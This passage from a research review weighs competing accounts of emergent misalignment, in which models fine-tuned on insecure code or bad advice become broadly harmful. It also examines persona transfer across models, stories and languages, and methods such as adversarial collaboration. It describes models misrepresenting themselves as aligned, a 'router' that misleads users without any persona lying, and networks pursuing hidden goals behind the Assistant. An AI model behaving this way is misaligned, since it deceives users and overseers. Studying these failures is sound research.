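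Suppose one question is put to two characters, a police officer who averages 4 and an artist who averages 2. The susceptibility is 1. If training turns them into caricatures who average 5 and 0, the susceptibility rises to 2.5. If repeated answers typically vary by 0.2 points, the robustness is 5, and if they vary by 0.8, it is 1.25.

Training on insecure code raised susceptibility by 70% on average across the four models and lowered robustness by 75%. The models also gave extreme answers far more often. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of answers originally, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. A personality questionnaire gave similar results for GPT-4o. The models did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, so they hadn't simply become less capable.

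Most of the fall in robustness is unrelated to harm. Training on secure code lowered robustness by 60%, which means repeated answers varied roughly 2.5 times as much as before, compared with about 4 times as much after training on insecure code. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were as well aligned after training on secure code as before, so a large loss of consistency doesn't by itself make a model harmful.

The rise in susceptibility is more specific to insecure code, but it is odd evidence that the characters became less distinct. A model that could no longer tell the police officer from the artist should give them similar answers, which would lower susceptibility. Costa and Vicente interpret the rise as a loss of nuance, because characters with moderate opinions become extreme. That is reasonable, but it lets either a rise or a fall count as damage. They left a fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, out of the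 main analysis because either kind of training made it answer most questions with code. Its susceptibility barely changed, which they attributed partly to its giving the same rating nearly every time. The collapse account would be easier to refute if it included a prediction, made beforehand, of which way susceptibility should go.

They also measured the effective number of directions along which one Qwen model's activations for 1,000 characters varied. In the final layer, the number was 10.5% lower than in the original model, about 7 percentage points more than training on secure code could explain. A shift that moves all the characters together doesn't affect this measure, so a general move towards villainy wouldn't produce this result. But the excess over secure code averaged only half a percentage point across all 94 layers, and they trained each version only once.

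Their most direct argument against a pure character shift compares the trained models with villains. They had the original models play eight villains, including a corrupt gang enforcer and a cult lieutenant. The villains rated care and fairness low, while the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, rated almost everything high. So the trained Assistant did not answer like any of these villains. However, all eight were openly cruel. A villain who pretends to be good would rate care and fairness high, so a better test would include some villains of that kind.

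### The experiment that would separate shift from collapse

Costa and Vicente's proposed experiment trains a model on harmful examples while penalising changes in its other characters' questionnaire answers. The combined objective could be written as

$$L = L_{\text{harmful examples}} + \lambda \sum_{p,\,q} D(P_{\text{original}},\, P_{\text{trained}}),$$

where $D$ measures how different the two models' answers are for character $p$ and question $q$, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. The experimenters might use 80 of the characters and 20 of the questions for the penalty and keep the rest for testing. Otherwise the model could memorise the right questionnaire answers while its grasp of the characters decayed.

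If the Assistant became harmful while the 20 characters stayed intact, that would count against collapse. A harmless Assistant would be harder to interpret, because any penalty that keeps a model close to its original state might prevent the harm. The experimenters would therefore need to check that the model had still learned to write insecure code. They would also need to train a second model with an unrelated penalty of similar strength, perhaps one that preserves its answers to general-knowledge questions. Collapse would look like a cause only if the penalty on characters prevented much more harm than the unrelated one.

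### What the trained models say about themselves and the world

Weckauff and colleagues found in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* that three of six harmful models picked the aligned description of themselves in all 150 trials. The character-shift account doesn't readily explain this, but the collapse account doesn't explain it well either, because a model whose idea of the Assistant had broken down should give inconsistent answers.

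The other three models, trained on financial, sports and medical advice, were consistent in the opposite way. When shown one of their most harmful answers beside an alternative, they picked their own 99%, 93% and 88% of the time, respectively, but they recognised their harmless answers no better than chance. One research group produced all three sets of advice in the same question-and-answer format, so the way the examples were written may matter as much as the topic.

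Weckauff and colleagues gave these three models another 600 training examples in which an AI assistant claimed to be conscious, and the models became less harmful. Examples in which the assistant denied being conscious worked about as well, perhaps because both kinds returned the models to the character of the ordinary AI assistant. That would fit the character-shift account. Such a small and unrelated set of examples would be unlikely to repair damaged machinery, though the researchers did not test whether the models' other characters recovered.

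Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared a harmful model with models that were only playing a part. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true, and scaled its scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Then they had Llama 3.3 70B play fifteen historical figures, such as Darwin, and scored false claims that these people would have believed, such as that an invisible aether carries light.

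| Kind of training | Rise in the score of false claims | Stood by a false claim when challenged | Reasoned from it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 examples of a historical character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| A longer procedure that also has the character describe itself | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful advice (emergent misalignment) | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The largest rise, 0.28, was for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities. The harmful model also stood by false claims 56% of the time and ordinary true ones 35% of the time, so it hadn't simply become more likely to stand by any claim. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world.

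This counts against the idea that harmful training does no more than a prompt that asks for a villain. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers told the historical models to play Darwin in every test and gave the harmful model no such instruction. The historical models could therefore treat Darwin as a role and keep the Assistant's knowledge. On Marks and colleagues' account, training on harmful advice changes who the Assistant is, and a changed Assistant might well hold different opinions from an Assistant playing a role. A fairer comparison would train the Assistant to believe in the aether, without mentioning Darwin, and use the same number of examples. The researchers also acknowledge that their classifier may respond to how plausible a statement sounds.

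### How far the harm reaches

Li and colleagues collected 822 ordinary user prompts that could be answered harmfully. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each model's activations for each prompt lay from the average for the training examples. They then trained six open-weight models on harmful data sets, using twelve combinations of model and data set, and scored how harmful the answers were. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The original models showed almost no such pattern.

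This is a prediction from the model as it was before training, which the persona accounts have rarely managed. The result is somewhat less impressive than the correlation makes it look, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooth out much of the variation between individual answers, and comes from whichever layer of the network gave the best correlation. The automatic judge's scores also correlated only 0.60 with human ratings. Still, the pattern appeared in all twelve combinations.

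Li and colleagues rewrote training examples of bad medical advice as code snippets, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. The code versions produced about half as much broad harm as the advice versions. The character-shift account has trouble explaining this difference, since someone who gives dangerous medical advice in a program is presumably as dangerous as someone who gives it in conversation. The distance account predicts the difference because most of the test questions are conversational.

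Li and colleagues also prompted models to act as an evil character, and found that harm then did not depend on distance. They take this to refute the idea that harmful training switches the model to an evil persona, and it does refute a complete switch. But Marks and colleagues claim that a model can have different versions of the Assistant in different contexts. If so, a model that has seen the Assistant misbehave only in conversations about medicine might misbehave mostly in similar conversations, though their account doesn't imply that it would.

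These models also have no single harmful character, or at least no single direction in their activations for one. In Olmo 3.1 32B, Li and colleagues found that training on medical and on financial advice shifted the activations in similar directions (0.77, where 1 means identical), while training on insecure code shifted them in an unrelated direction (−0.04 compared with medical advice). Deleting the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more harmful. Drake and Eberstadt also found that the directions for different data sets mostly differ, but in their Qwen models the most similar pair was code and medical advice.

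### Where the accounts compete

Some of these accounts answer different questions. The character-shift account describes what changed in the model, the ease-of-optimisation account explains why training stopped there, and the distance account describes which prompts the change affects. All three could be true of the same model. If training can change the model only a little, it might settle on a harmful character because that is the easiest way to fit the data, and the character might appear mainly in conversations like those the model was trained on.

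The explanations do compete on some points. The shift and collapse accounts differ on whether the other characters survive, which Costa and Vicente's experiment could settle. If full fine-tuning and LoRA teach a model different things from the same examples, the examples alone don't determine the Assistant's character. The distance account couldn't explain that difference either, because distances measured before training are the same for both methods.

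In the table, "excludes" means a result rules out the simplest form of the account as a complete explanation. "Silent" means the account implies nothing about the result.

| Result | Character shift | Persona-model collapse | Ease of optimisation | Distance from training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bad examples make a model broadly harmful | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Requesting the insecure code in the prompt prevents the harm, in most studies | Predicts | Fits | Fits | Fits |
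| Deleting a pre-existing direction during training prevents the harm and the narrow lesson | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Adding that direction to an untrained model makes it harmful | Predicts | Weighs against | Fits | Silent |
| Insecure code does broad harm to a Qwen model with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning | Excludes | Silent | Fits only if ease depends on the method | Excludes |
| Other characters become more extreme and less consistent | Excludes | Predicts | Silent | Silent |
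| Secure code also makes characters inconsistent, but GPT models stay harmless | Fits | Weighs against | Silent | Silent |
| Three of six harmful models always describe themselves as aligned | Weighs against | Weighs against | Silent | Silent |
| Harmful training changes what a model treats as true more than role-play does | Weighs against | Fits | Silent | Silent |
| Harm fades with distance from the training examples | Weighs against | Silent | Silent | Predicts |

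## Whether findings carry over to new models and tasks

Training on insecure code made one Qwen model broadly harmful with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning, and training on bad advice did less damage once researchers had rewritten the advice as code. Results that depend this much on the set-up may not transfer to another model, prompt, language or task. Rerunning the same study does little to test whether they transfer, because a frozen model will usually give the same results. Persona accounts, which attribute a model's behaviour to a character's traits, imply that the same character should behave in recognisably similar ways when the model or the task changes.

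### The same persona in another model

Researchers often describe a persona in a prompt, for example someone who avoids risks. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested whether the effects of such personas in one model help predict their effects in another. They asked models to choose between two answers, changed one attribute of the persona at a time, and recorded how much the log odds of the choice shifted. The experiment covered 57 attributes in seven pairs of small open-weight models, each pair a base model and its post-trained version.

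They then looked for a rule that describes how post-training changes these effects. If $x$ is an effect in the base model and $y$ the same effect after training, the simplest rule is $y = gx$, with one multiplier $g$ for everything. A richer rule has a separate multiplier for each attribute $a$ and kind of task $b$,

$$y = g_{ab}\,x.$$

Suppose describing the persona as a risk-taker moves the base model's log odds by 0.4, and describing her as a woman moves them by 0.2. If training multiplied both effects by 2, they would become 0.8 and 0.4. If each effect had its own multiplier, the effect of risk-taking could triple while the effect of gender halved. Something similar happened in OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Training strengthened the effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task.

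The researchers fitted both rules on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. A shared multiplier accounted for between 62% and 79% of the size of the effects. Separate multipliers added 3.1 percentage points in OLMo-3 and 1.3 in Qwen 2.5, but the evidence for an improvement in the other models was weaker.

The separate multipliers did not transfer between models. Zhou and colleagues used each model's multipliers to predict each of the other six, 42 combinations in all, and allowed one adjustment for overall strength. In 40 of the 42, the other model's multipliers predicted worse than a single shared multiplier. A second adjustment removed the significant losses, but the typical gain was then only 0.03 points. The multipliers did not transfer usefully even between Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1, which share a base model.

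A base model's response to a persona is a good guide to the trained model's response, but researchers have to measure again which attributes training favours. The part that carries over fits the persona selection model, since training mostly strengthens or weakens responses that the base model already had. But this method treats training as a multiplier on those responses, so it would hardly detect a new mechanism that training created.

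Multipliers also carried over poorly when the prompt was reworded within a single model. In all six pairs tested, new multipliers predicted better than the old ones adjusted for overall strength. The old and new sets had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, which would wrongly suggest that they were interchangeable. The correlations were that high only because both sets had a similar large average, and without it they fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. Changing only the example questions in the prompt did less harm, and the old multipliers still helped in four of the six pairs.

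Adding more information about a persona can almost erase the effect of a single trait. In base models, a trait inserted into a full biography had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone, though the length of the prompt may be partly responsible.

### The same persona in another story

Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, changed the story around a task while keeping the task's structure the same. They built three text games in which a player works through four stages and can read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move around. The player is a student investigating a disease on an island in the first game, an engineer looking for a computer fault at a company in the second, and a detective solving a theft in a mansion in the third. Three models played every game as each of ten personas, such as a careful reader and someone who likes to learn by talking,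 for 1,890 sessions in total.

The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. All three models read most in the company story, talked most in the island story and tested most in the mansion story. In two of the three models, more talking on the island and more testing in the mansion were associated with less success, so these habits weren't sensible adaptations to the games.

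Within a game, success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. But a classifier trained to recognise the ten personas from their play was right 32% of the time in the same game and 10.4% of the time in a different one, compared with 10% for guessing.

This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that a character's traits explain behaviour, because the story changed the character too. The instructions that set the scene also told the model that it was a student, an engineer or a detective, and we expect detectives to look for physical evidence. An experimenter could separate role from setting by sending the detective to investigate the computer fault. If the detective still ran more tests than the engineer, the role would explain part of what the researchers attributed to the story.

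Wang and colleagues made one prediction in advance, that GPT-4o would talk more in a fourth game they built, about a kitchen inspector, than it did on average in the other three. They expected this because cooking scenes often involve people working together. Talking made up 21.3% of its actions in the kitchen game, compared with an average of 17.7% in the others. Predicting the kitchen game's rank among the four would have been riskier than predicting only that it would be above the average.

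### The same persona in another language

Researchers can study how a model's advice varies between cultures by asking a question in Korean, or by asking it in English and telling the model that it is a native Korean speaker. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) compared the two methods for twelve languages and eight models, using 600 questions from an online forum about relationships with friends, family and colleagues. In one test the models chose between confronting the other person, redirecting the conflict (for example through a mediator or a compromise) and withdrawing.

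| How the researchers asked | Confront | Redirect | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English, with no persona | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| In English, as a native speaker of another language | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |
| In the other language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |

Using the language reduced confrontation by 5.3 points, while the persona reduced it by 1.8. Still, languages with more confrontation under one method often had more under the other. In open-ended answers, the persona led to more friendly and supportive words but less practical help with what to say and when.

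A persona theorist could plausibly say that writing in Korean is stronger evidence of a Korean author than a sentence saying the author is Korean, but the theory doesn't imply how much stronger. Won and Hu also say they don't know which method comes closer to the advice real speakers would give.

### Which effects survive rephrasing

Several of these researchers checked their results by changing the wording or format of their prompts. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) did the same. It found that models chose their own learning goals differently from people, and that telling the models to act as human participants made little difference.

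| Effect | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The story affects whether a model reads, talks or tests | They replaced the names of the actions with codes | Held in all three games |
| Models choose goals differently from people | They replaced the goals and actions with nonsense words | Held |
| A native-speaker persona confronts more than the language itself does | They described the speaker in two other ways | Held, but its size varied |
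| Training strengthens some attributes more than others in OLMo-3 | They reversed the order of answers, used a chat format and wrote new questions | Held |
| Each attribute has a particular multiplier | They reworded the prompt | Changed |
| A persona who likes conversation stands out in every game | They described the same preference in abstract terms | Almost disappeared |

The broad effects mostly carried over, though their exact sizes changed. Meehl recommended numerical predictions, but the predictions that transfer best are of broad effects, which a false theory can most easily get right.

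The last row is the most troubling for persona accounts. The persona's original description said that it "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion", and the new version said that it "values collaborative epistemic exchange". Wang and colleagues measured how consistently the persona differed from the average player across the games, on a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent. Its score fell from 0.22 to 0.01, and a second persona's fell from 0.86 to 0.37. The researchers concluded that a persona carries over when its description names actions available in every game.

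If a model had formed an idea of a sociable person, the character should have talked a lot however the prompt described her. The models may instead have treated the word "conversation" as an instruction to talk. But the abstract description was also very obscure, with phrases such as "intersubjective knowledge construction". A fairer test would describe her in plain words that don't name an action, such as "she is warm and hates working alone".

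### What might act besides the persona

In all these experiments, the persona was a description in a prompt. Marks and colleagues' account is mainly about the Assistant, so it could hold even if prompted personas transfer badly. It would be weakened more if something other than the Assistant often determined what an AI system does, and they describe a range of views on whether anything else does.

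On the shoggoth view, at one extreme, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them. It would be like an actor who makes Hamlet call for higher pay for actors, except that its goals might not be human ones. In a situation very unlike its training, the network might stop playing the part. On the operating system view, at the other extreme, the network is a neutral simulation engine and any goals belong to the characters. Post-training might add something like a content filter, but no new goals.

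Between these extremes, a simple mechanism might choose which persona to use. Marks and colleagues call this the router view. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to make Alice lie, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, no character lies, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, but the system still misleads the user. A researcher who looked for signs of dishonesty in the active persona would find none. Marks and colleagues think that such a router would be crude and that its aim would be easy to guess from the training.

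Some of their evidence counts against strong versions of the shoggoth view. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue format, it continued them as if they were part of a computer file, as a base model might. If the network had strong goals of its own, we might expect signs of them outside conversations.

Other evidence counts against a purely neutral engine. Unlike its base model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually gave the outcome it preferred in the coin-flip story, even though the user was supposed to be writing. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no dialogue around it, it always changed the subject.

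Both results are what the Assistant would want, so they could equally well come from its traits leaking or from the network having similar preferences. Finding a preference the Assistant doesn't share would be more informative. If stories kept ending in a way that the Assistant consistently rejected when asked, leakage would be a poor explanation.

Evidence from inside models is also inconclusive. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues in which under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Those features often concerned behaviour that matters for safety, such as refusing requests, and even a few features can have a large influence. In GPT-4o, a single feature strongly affected emergent misalignment. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that classifiers could detect emotion in base models' activations as well as in those of post-trained models, and presents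 this as direct support for persona selection. But any network that predicts stories about people probably has to represent emotions, so most rival accounts would predict this too. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf found the harmful directions in a model that had already been through post-training, so the result doesn't show which stage of training produced them.

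### Heavier reinforcement learning

Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give models more opportunity to learn goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from any character. The Assistant might become less important if developers trained models on tasks unlike anything a person does, such as running hundreds of factories directly. But pre-training data now includes text about earlier chatbots, so later models have a fuller idea of an AI assistant to build on.

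Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not find that their account became a worse guide to behaviour that year. They already found the account useful, and they describe this as an intuitive impression, with no measurement to support it.

*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), accepts that the account is roughly right for now but argues that it will fail as a plan for making ASI safe. A model that reasons before it answers proposes several options and picks one, and a persona can influence both steps. For example, if Claude were controlling a robot that had to get past a baby to reach a coffee machine, a friendly Claude wouldn't propose kicking the baby out of the way, or would reject the idea after considering the result.

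Reinforcement learning makes a model better at proposing and choosing. The post argues that with enough of it, the model would think in concepts that no person or fictional character has ever used. The training text couldn't show what a kind character would do in a situation described in those concepts, so the model would have to extrapolate. People who became far more intelligent would have to extrapolate too, but how they did so wouldn't be shaped by being repeatedly rewarded for solving maths and programming problems. The post therefore predicts that the model would end up with different values from the ones people would reach.

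One reader replied that the motives that post-training strengthens would mostly persist, because a model wouldn't suddenly start working out from scratch how a superintelligence behaves. A character that only pretended to care might turn on people once it had power, but it would have been bad from the start. Another reader pointed out that people who enhanced their own intelligence would also have no example of a kind superintelligence to imitate.

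The post and the persona selection model could both be right. The Assistant's character might keep predicting new models' behavior for years, and its values might still go wrong once models are far more capable than we are. Both possibilities depend on whether reinforcement learning mainly selects among characters a model can already play or builds something new.

The closest test so far is by Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*. They studied reinforcement learning in which a program checks each final answer and rewards correct ones. In their simplified mathematical model, this training selects among styles of writing. If $w_s$ is the weight on style $s$, $\mu_s$ is the chance that a solution in that style is correct, and $k$ is greater than 1 and measures how strongly the rewards count, then

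$$w_s' \propto w_s\,\big[1 + (k-1)\,\mu_s\big].$$

Suppose that a model writes like an adult 70% of the time and like a child 30% of the time, and that its answers are right half the time in the adult style and a tenth of the time in the child style. With $k = 100$, training multiplies the adult style's weight by 50.5 and the child style's by 10.9 before rescaling. The child style's share falls to about 8%, although the program did not check style. This is close to persona selection, with correct answers as the evidence. But a style that starts with no weight cannot gain any, so the equation assumes that training creates no new kind of character, and whether it does is the point in dispute.

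Oh and colleagues trained copies of one model in different ways. They gave each copy maths problems under 16 personas and separately measured how well it stayed in character in role-play.

| Further training | Maths accuracy, worst to best persona | Role-play score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% to 46.0% | 3.19 |
| Imitating correct solutions | 30.3% to 37.2% | 2.53 |
| Reinforcement learning | 34.0% to 49.6% | 3.06 |
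| Reinforcement learning with varied personas in the prompts | 41.0% to 48.6% | 3.41 |

They conclude that reinforcement learning makes models less sensitive to personas and can also weaken role-play. In this comparison, it weakened role-play only slightly, and training models to imitate correct solutions weakened it much more. Adding varied personas to the training prompts made role-play better than it was in the starting model. So reinforcement learning doesn't seem to inevitably weaken role-play, and much depends on what the training includes. These runs almost certainly involved far less training than commercial models receive, and they tested personas named in a prompt rather than the Assistant.

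*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes a control, called a told copy, that could help with the Assistant. Researchers take the model from before training and put the training examples, or a description of the training, in its prompt. If the told copy changes in the same way as the trained model, they can't claim that training did anything the prompt didn't. If the told copy doesn't change, training had an effect that the prompt didn't.

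Researchers could also apply Zhou and colleagues' method to copies of a model saved during a long run of reinforcement learning. They would measure how well the base model's persona effects, scaled by one multiplier, predict the effects in each copy. If post-training keeps selecting among existing characters, the predictions should stay about as good throughout the run. If the predictions got steadily worse, and a similar amount of other training didn't cause the same decline, reinforcement learning would probably be changing more than the strength of existing responses.

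## How opposed camps could test their theories together

The groups that studied emergent misalignment in 2026 each designed their own tests and interpreted their own results. A rival can accept all of a study's measurements and still reject its conclusion by disputing an assumption that nobody discussed beforehand. Scientists in other fields have tried designing each experiment so that any result would rule something out, and some have planned experiments with their opponents.

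### Ruling out explanations one at a time

In *Strong Inference*, Platt (1964) asked why molecular biology and particle physics were advancing so much faster than other sciences. He thought the main reason was a habit of reasoning he called strong inference. A scientist lists several possible explanations, devises an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one of them, and runs it carefully enough to get a clear answer. She then divides the surviving explanations into more specific ones and starts again.

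One of Platt's examples was Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl's work on how cells copy DNA, which has two strands. The old strands might stay together, or separate and each gain a new partner. Meselson and Stahl grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen, moved them to ordinary nitrogen and measured the density of their DNA. If the old strands stayed together, one round of copying would produce half heavy molecules and half light ones. If they separated, every molecule would have one heavy strand and one light strand. All the molecules had the intermediate density, so the old strands had not stayed together. A third possibility was that cells break up the old strands and mix the pieces into all the new ones. The molecules would then still have been alike after a second round, but half were intermediate and half were light.

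Platt wanted scientists to consider several explanations partly because the geologist T. C. Chamberlin had observed that people with only one explanation become as fond of it as of a child, and begin to press the facts to fit it. Platt also recommended asking of any theory, "But sir, what experiment could disprove your hypothesis?" He told a story, possibly invented, about a chemistry professor who explained why one chemical bond was longer than another. When a student pointed out that it was shorter, the professor explained that just as easily.

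O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001), in *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, objected that Platt never showed that successful sciences use strong inference more than others do. They also argued that nobody can list every possible explanation. Suppose researchers give each of two explanations a 40% chance and reserve 20% for explanations nobody has thought of. An experiment then gives a result that the first explanation implied and the second excluded. If an unknown explanation would have produced the same result half the time, the probability of the first rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%, whereas strong inference with only the two explanations would have made it certain.

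Their other main objection is Meehl's, that every experiment also tests auxiliary hypotheses. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Le Verrier kept Newton's law by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune. He tried the same with Mercury, but the planet he proposed, Vulcan, didn't exist. The two failed predictions looked much the same at the time. One experiment therefore rarely refutes a theory, and it can be reasonable for defenders to adjust an assumption before abandoning the theory.

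Strong inference may not be the best way to find the truth. McDonald (1992), in *Is strong inference really superior to simple inference?*, reviewed an experiment in which people who made strong tests were much less likely to get close to the truth than people who tested a single false hypothesis. Strong inference is still useful when the main rival theories are known and their defenders can agree on the assumptions.

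### Two opponents and an arbiter

Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about the Linda problem, which describes an imaginary woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky thought people judge by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than a typical one.

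Other researchers found that the mistake often disappears when people estimate how many of 100 or 200 women like Linda fit each description. Kahneman and Tversky replied that it returns when different people judge the two descriptions. Hertwig suspected that some of those people had taken "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean everyone in either group, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean only colleagues who are friends. In that case, a larger estimate for that description would not be a mistake.

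Kahneman and Hertwig decided to run experiments together instead of exchanging critiques, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They described the procedure in Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, and called it adversarial collaboration. They recommended that:

- Opponents agree on an initial experiment and say beforehand which results would change their minds, at least to some extent.
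- They also say how they would interpret results they don't expect, and the arbiter records this.
- Everyone accepts that the first experiment will be inconclusive, and each side may then propose another.
- The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other refuses to cooperate.
- Both sides sign the article, work to deadlines and write separate discussions if they still disagree.

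For Linda, they tested the wording "bank tellers and are feminists", which is hard to read as everybody in either group. Kahneman predicted that people would still make the mistake with this wording, and Hertwig predicted they would not. Both expected the wording "bank tellers who are feminists" to prevent it. Different groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted each description. The table gives their average estimates.

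| Description | Initial experiment, with one unrelated item | Hertwig's experiment, with no other items | Kahneman's experiment, with five unrelated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bank tellers" | 25 | 21 | 14 |
| Joined with "and" | 40 | 30 | 26 |
| Joined with "and are" | 40 | 22 | 23 |
| Joined with "who are" | 35 | 23 | Not tested |

Kahneman was right about "and are" in the first experiment, but both he and Hertwig were wrong about "who are". Hertwig then proposed removing the unrelated item, "high school teachers", and his predictions held. Kahneman proposed adding several unrelated items and having students rank all the items first, and the mistake came back. Nobody had predicted that the unrelated items would matter so much.

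Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed about the reason. Kahneman thought that comparing several items encourages people to judge by resemblance, while a single item encourages them to read it carefully. He admitted that he had thought of this afterwards, but it led to a new prediction that the mistake should return if people judged a single item while slightly distracted. Hertwig pointed out that the extra items had lowered the estimate for "bank tellers" and hardly changed the one for "bank tellers and are feminists". Experimenters could therefore make the effect appear or disappear by choosing different unrelated items. But Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only part of the explanation, and Kahneman accepted that some conditions override judgment by resemblance.

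The method was older than they had realised. A published *Erratum* (2001) credits Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke with using a similar one in 1988, in a dispute about setting goals. The results have held up only partly. In 2021 Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the comparison of "and" with "and are" on 1,032 people, in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the effect for Linda but not for a second character, James, and no support for Hertwig's explanation, according to *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. An adversarial collaboration makes it harder to dispute what a result means, but the result still needs to be replicated.

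### A test of two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, measured by a quantity called phi. Its proponents expect the network with the most phi to lie mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important in that network.

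*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out predictions that proponents of both theories endorsed. It specified which results would support each theory, which would count against it, and which failures would be less conclusive because the methods might be at fault. Laboratories with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

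*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported results from 256 people. Participants watched faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and responded when a particular target appeared. The researchers used brain scanners for most participants, and recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 34 patients with epilepsy. Where they could, they adjusted their analyses on a third of the data and then applied them unchanged to the rest.

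| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what someone is seeing? | At the back, as predicted | At the front for the kind of image, but hardly at all for the direction a face was turned |
| What happens while an image stays in view? | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the image, as predicted | Activity at the front rose when the image appeared, but the predicted second burst when it vanished was missing |
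| Which areas synchronise? | The predicted lasting synchrony at the back was missing | The predicted brief synchrony with the front was missing on the agreed measure, but appeared on another |

The missing second burst was the most damaging result for workspace theory. None of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pattern, although the same analysis found it in ten electrodes elsewhere. Insensitive equipment probably doesn't explain this, because many of the front electrodes had responded when the images appeared. The missing synchrony was the most damaging result for integrated information theory, but its defenders could more plausibly blame the measurements, since only 12 electrodes covered the early visual areas.

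Ferrante and colleagues described the main challenges to each theory, let each camp add its interpretation, and gave no verdict of their own, inviting readers to weigh the evidence. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, proponents of workspace theory have since published their own interpretation of the data. Other researchers had already joined the dispute. In September 2023, after the consortium announced its first results, more than a hundred signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that the experiments had tested predictions with little logical connection to the theory's core ideas.

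Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem. Phi is difficult to test directly, so they tested predictions about where and when the brain should be active. If those predictions failed, theorists could change the brain areas and keep the mathematics. Melloni and colleagues had called the claim about the back of the brain an auxiliary prediction of integrated information theory. A vague connection between a theory's core and its predictions is therefore as harmful as a vague prediction. For each prediction, the opponents should also write down how much a failure would reduce their belief in the core, and what else they would have to change to keep it.

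The collaboration still produced firmer results than either camp would probably have obtained alone, because both had accepted the tests in advance. It is continuing, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test the same theories on monkeys and mice. This could help because Ferrante and colleagues had no recordings from single neurons.

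### Automating the procedure

In principle, much of this work could be done by computer. Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026), in *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, built a system in which language models act as the opponents. Each one represents a theory, together with computer models that put the theory into practice. The opponents look at where the models' predictions differ and propose experiments. The system then chooses the experiment with the highest expected information gain, which is how much the result should reduce uncertainty about which theory is true:

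$$\text{gain} = H(T) - \text{average over results of } H(T \mid \text{result}),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose two theories are equally likely. If one gives a 90% chance of a "yes" and the other 10%, a single answer gains 0.53 bits on average. If the chances are 60% and 50%, it gains only 0.007 bits, so an experimenter would need about seventy times as many answers to learn as much. After each result, the system updates its belief in the theories, and the opponents criticise each other and may revise their models.

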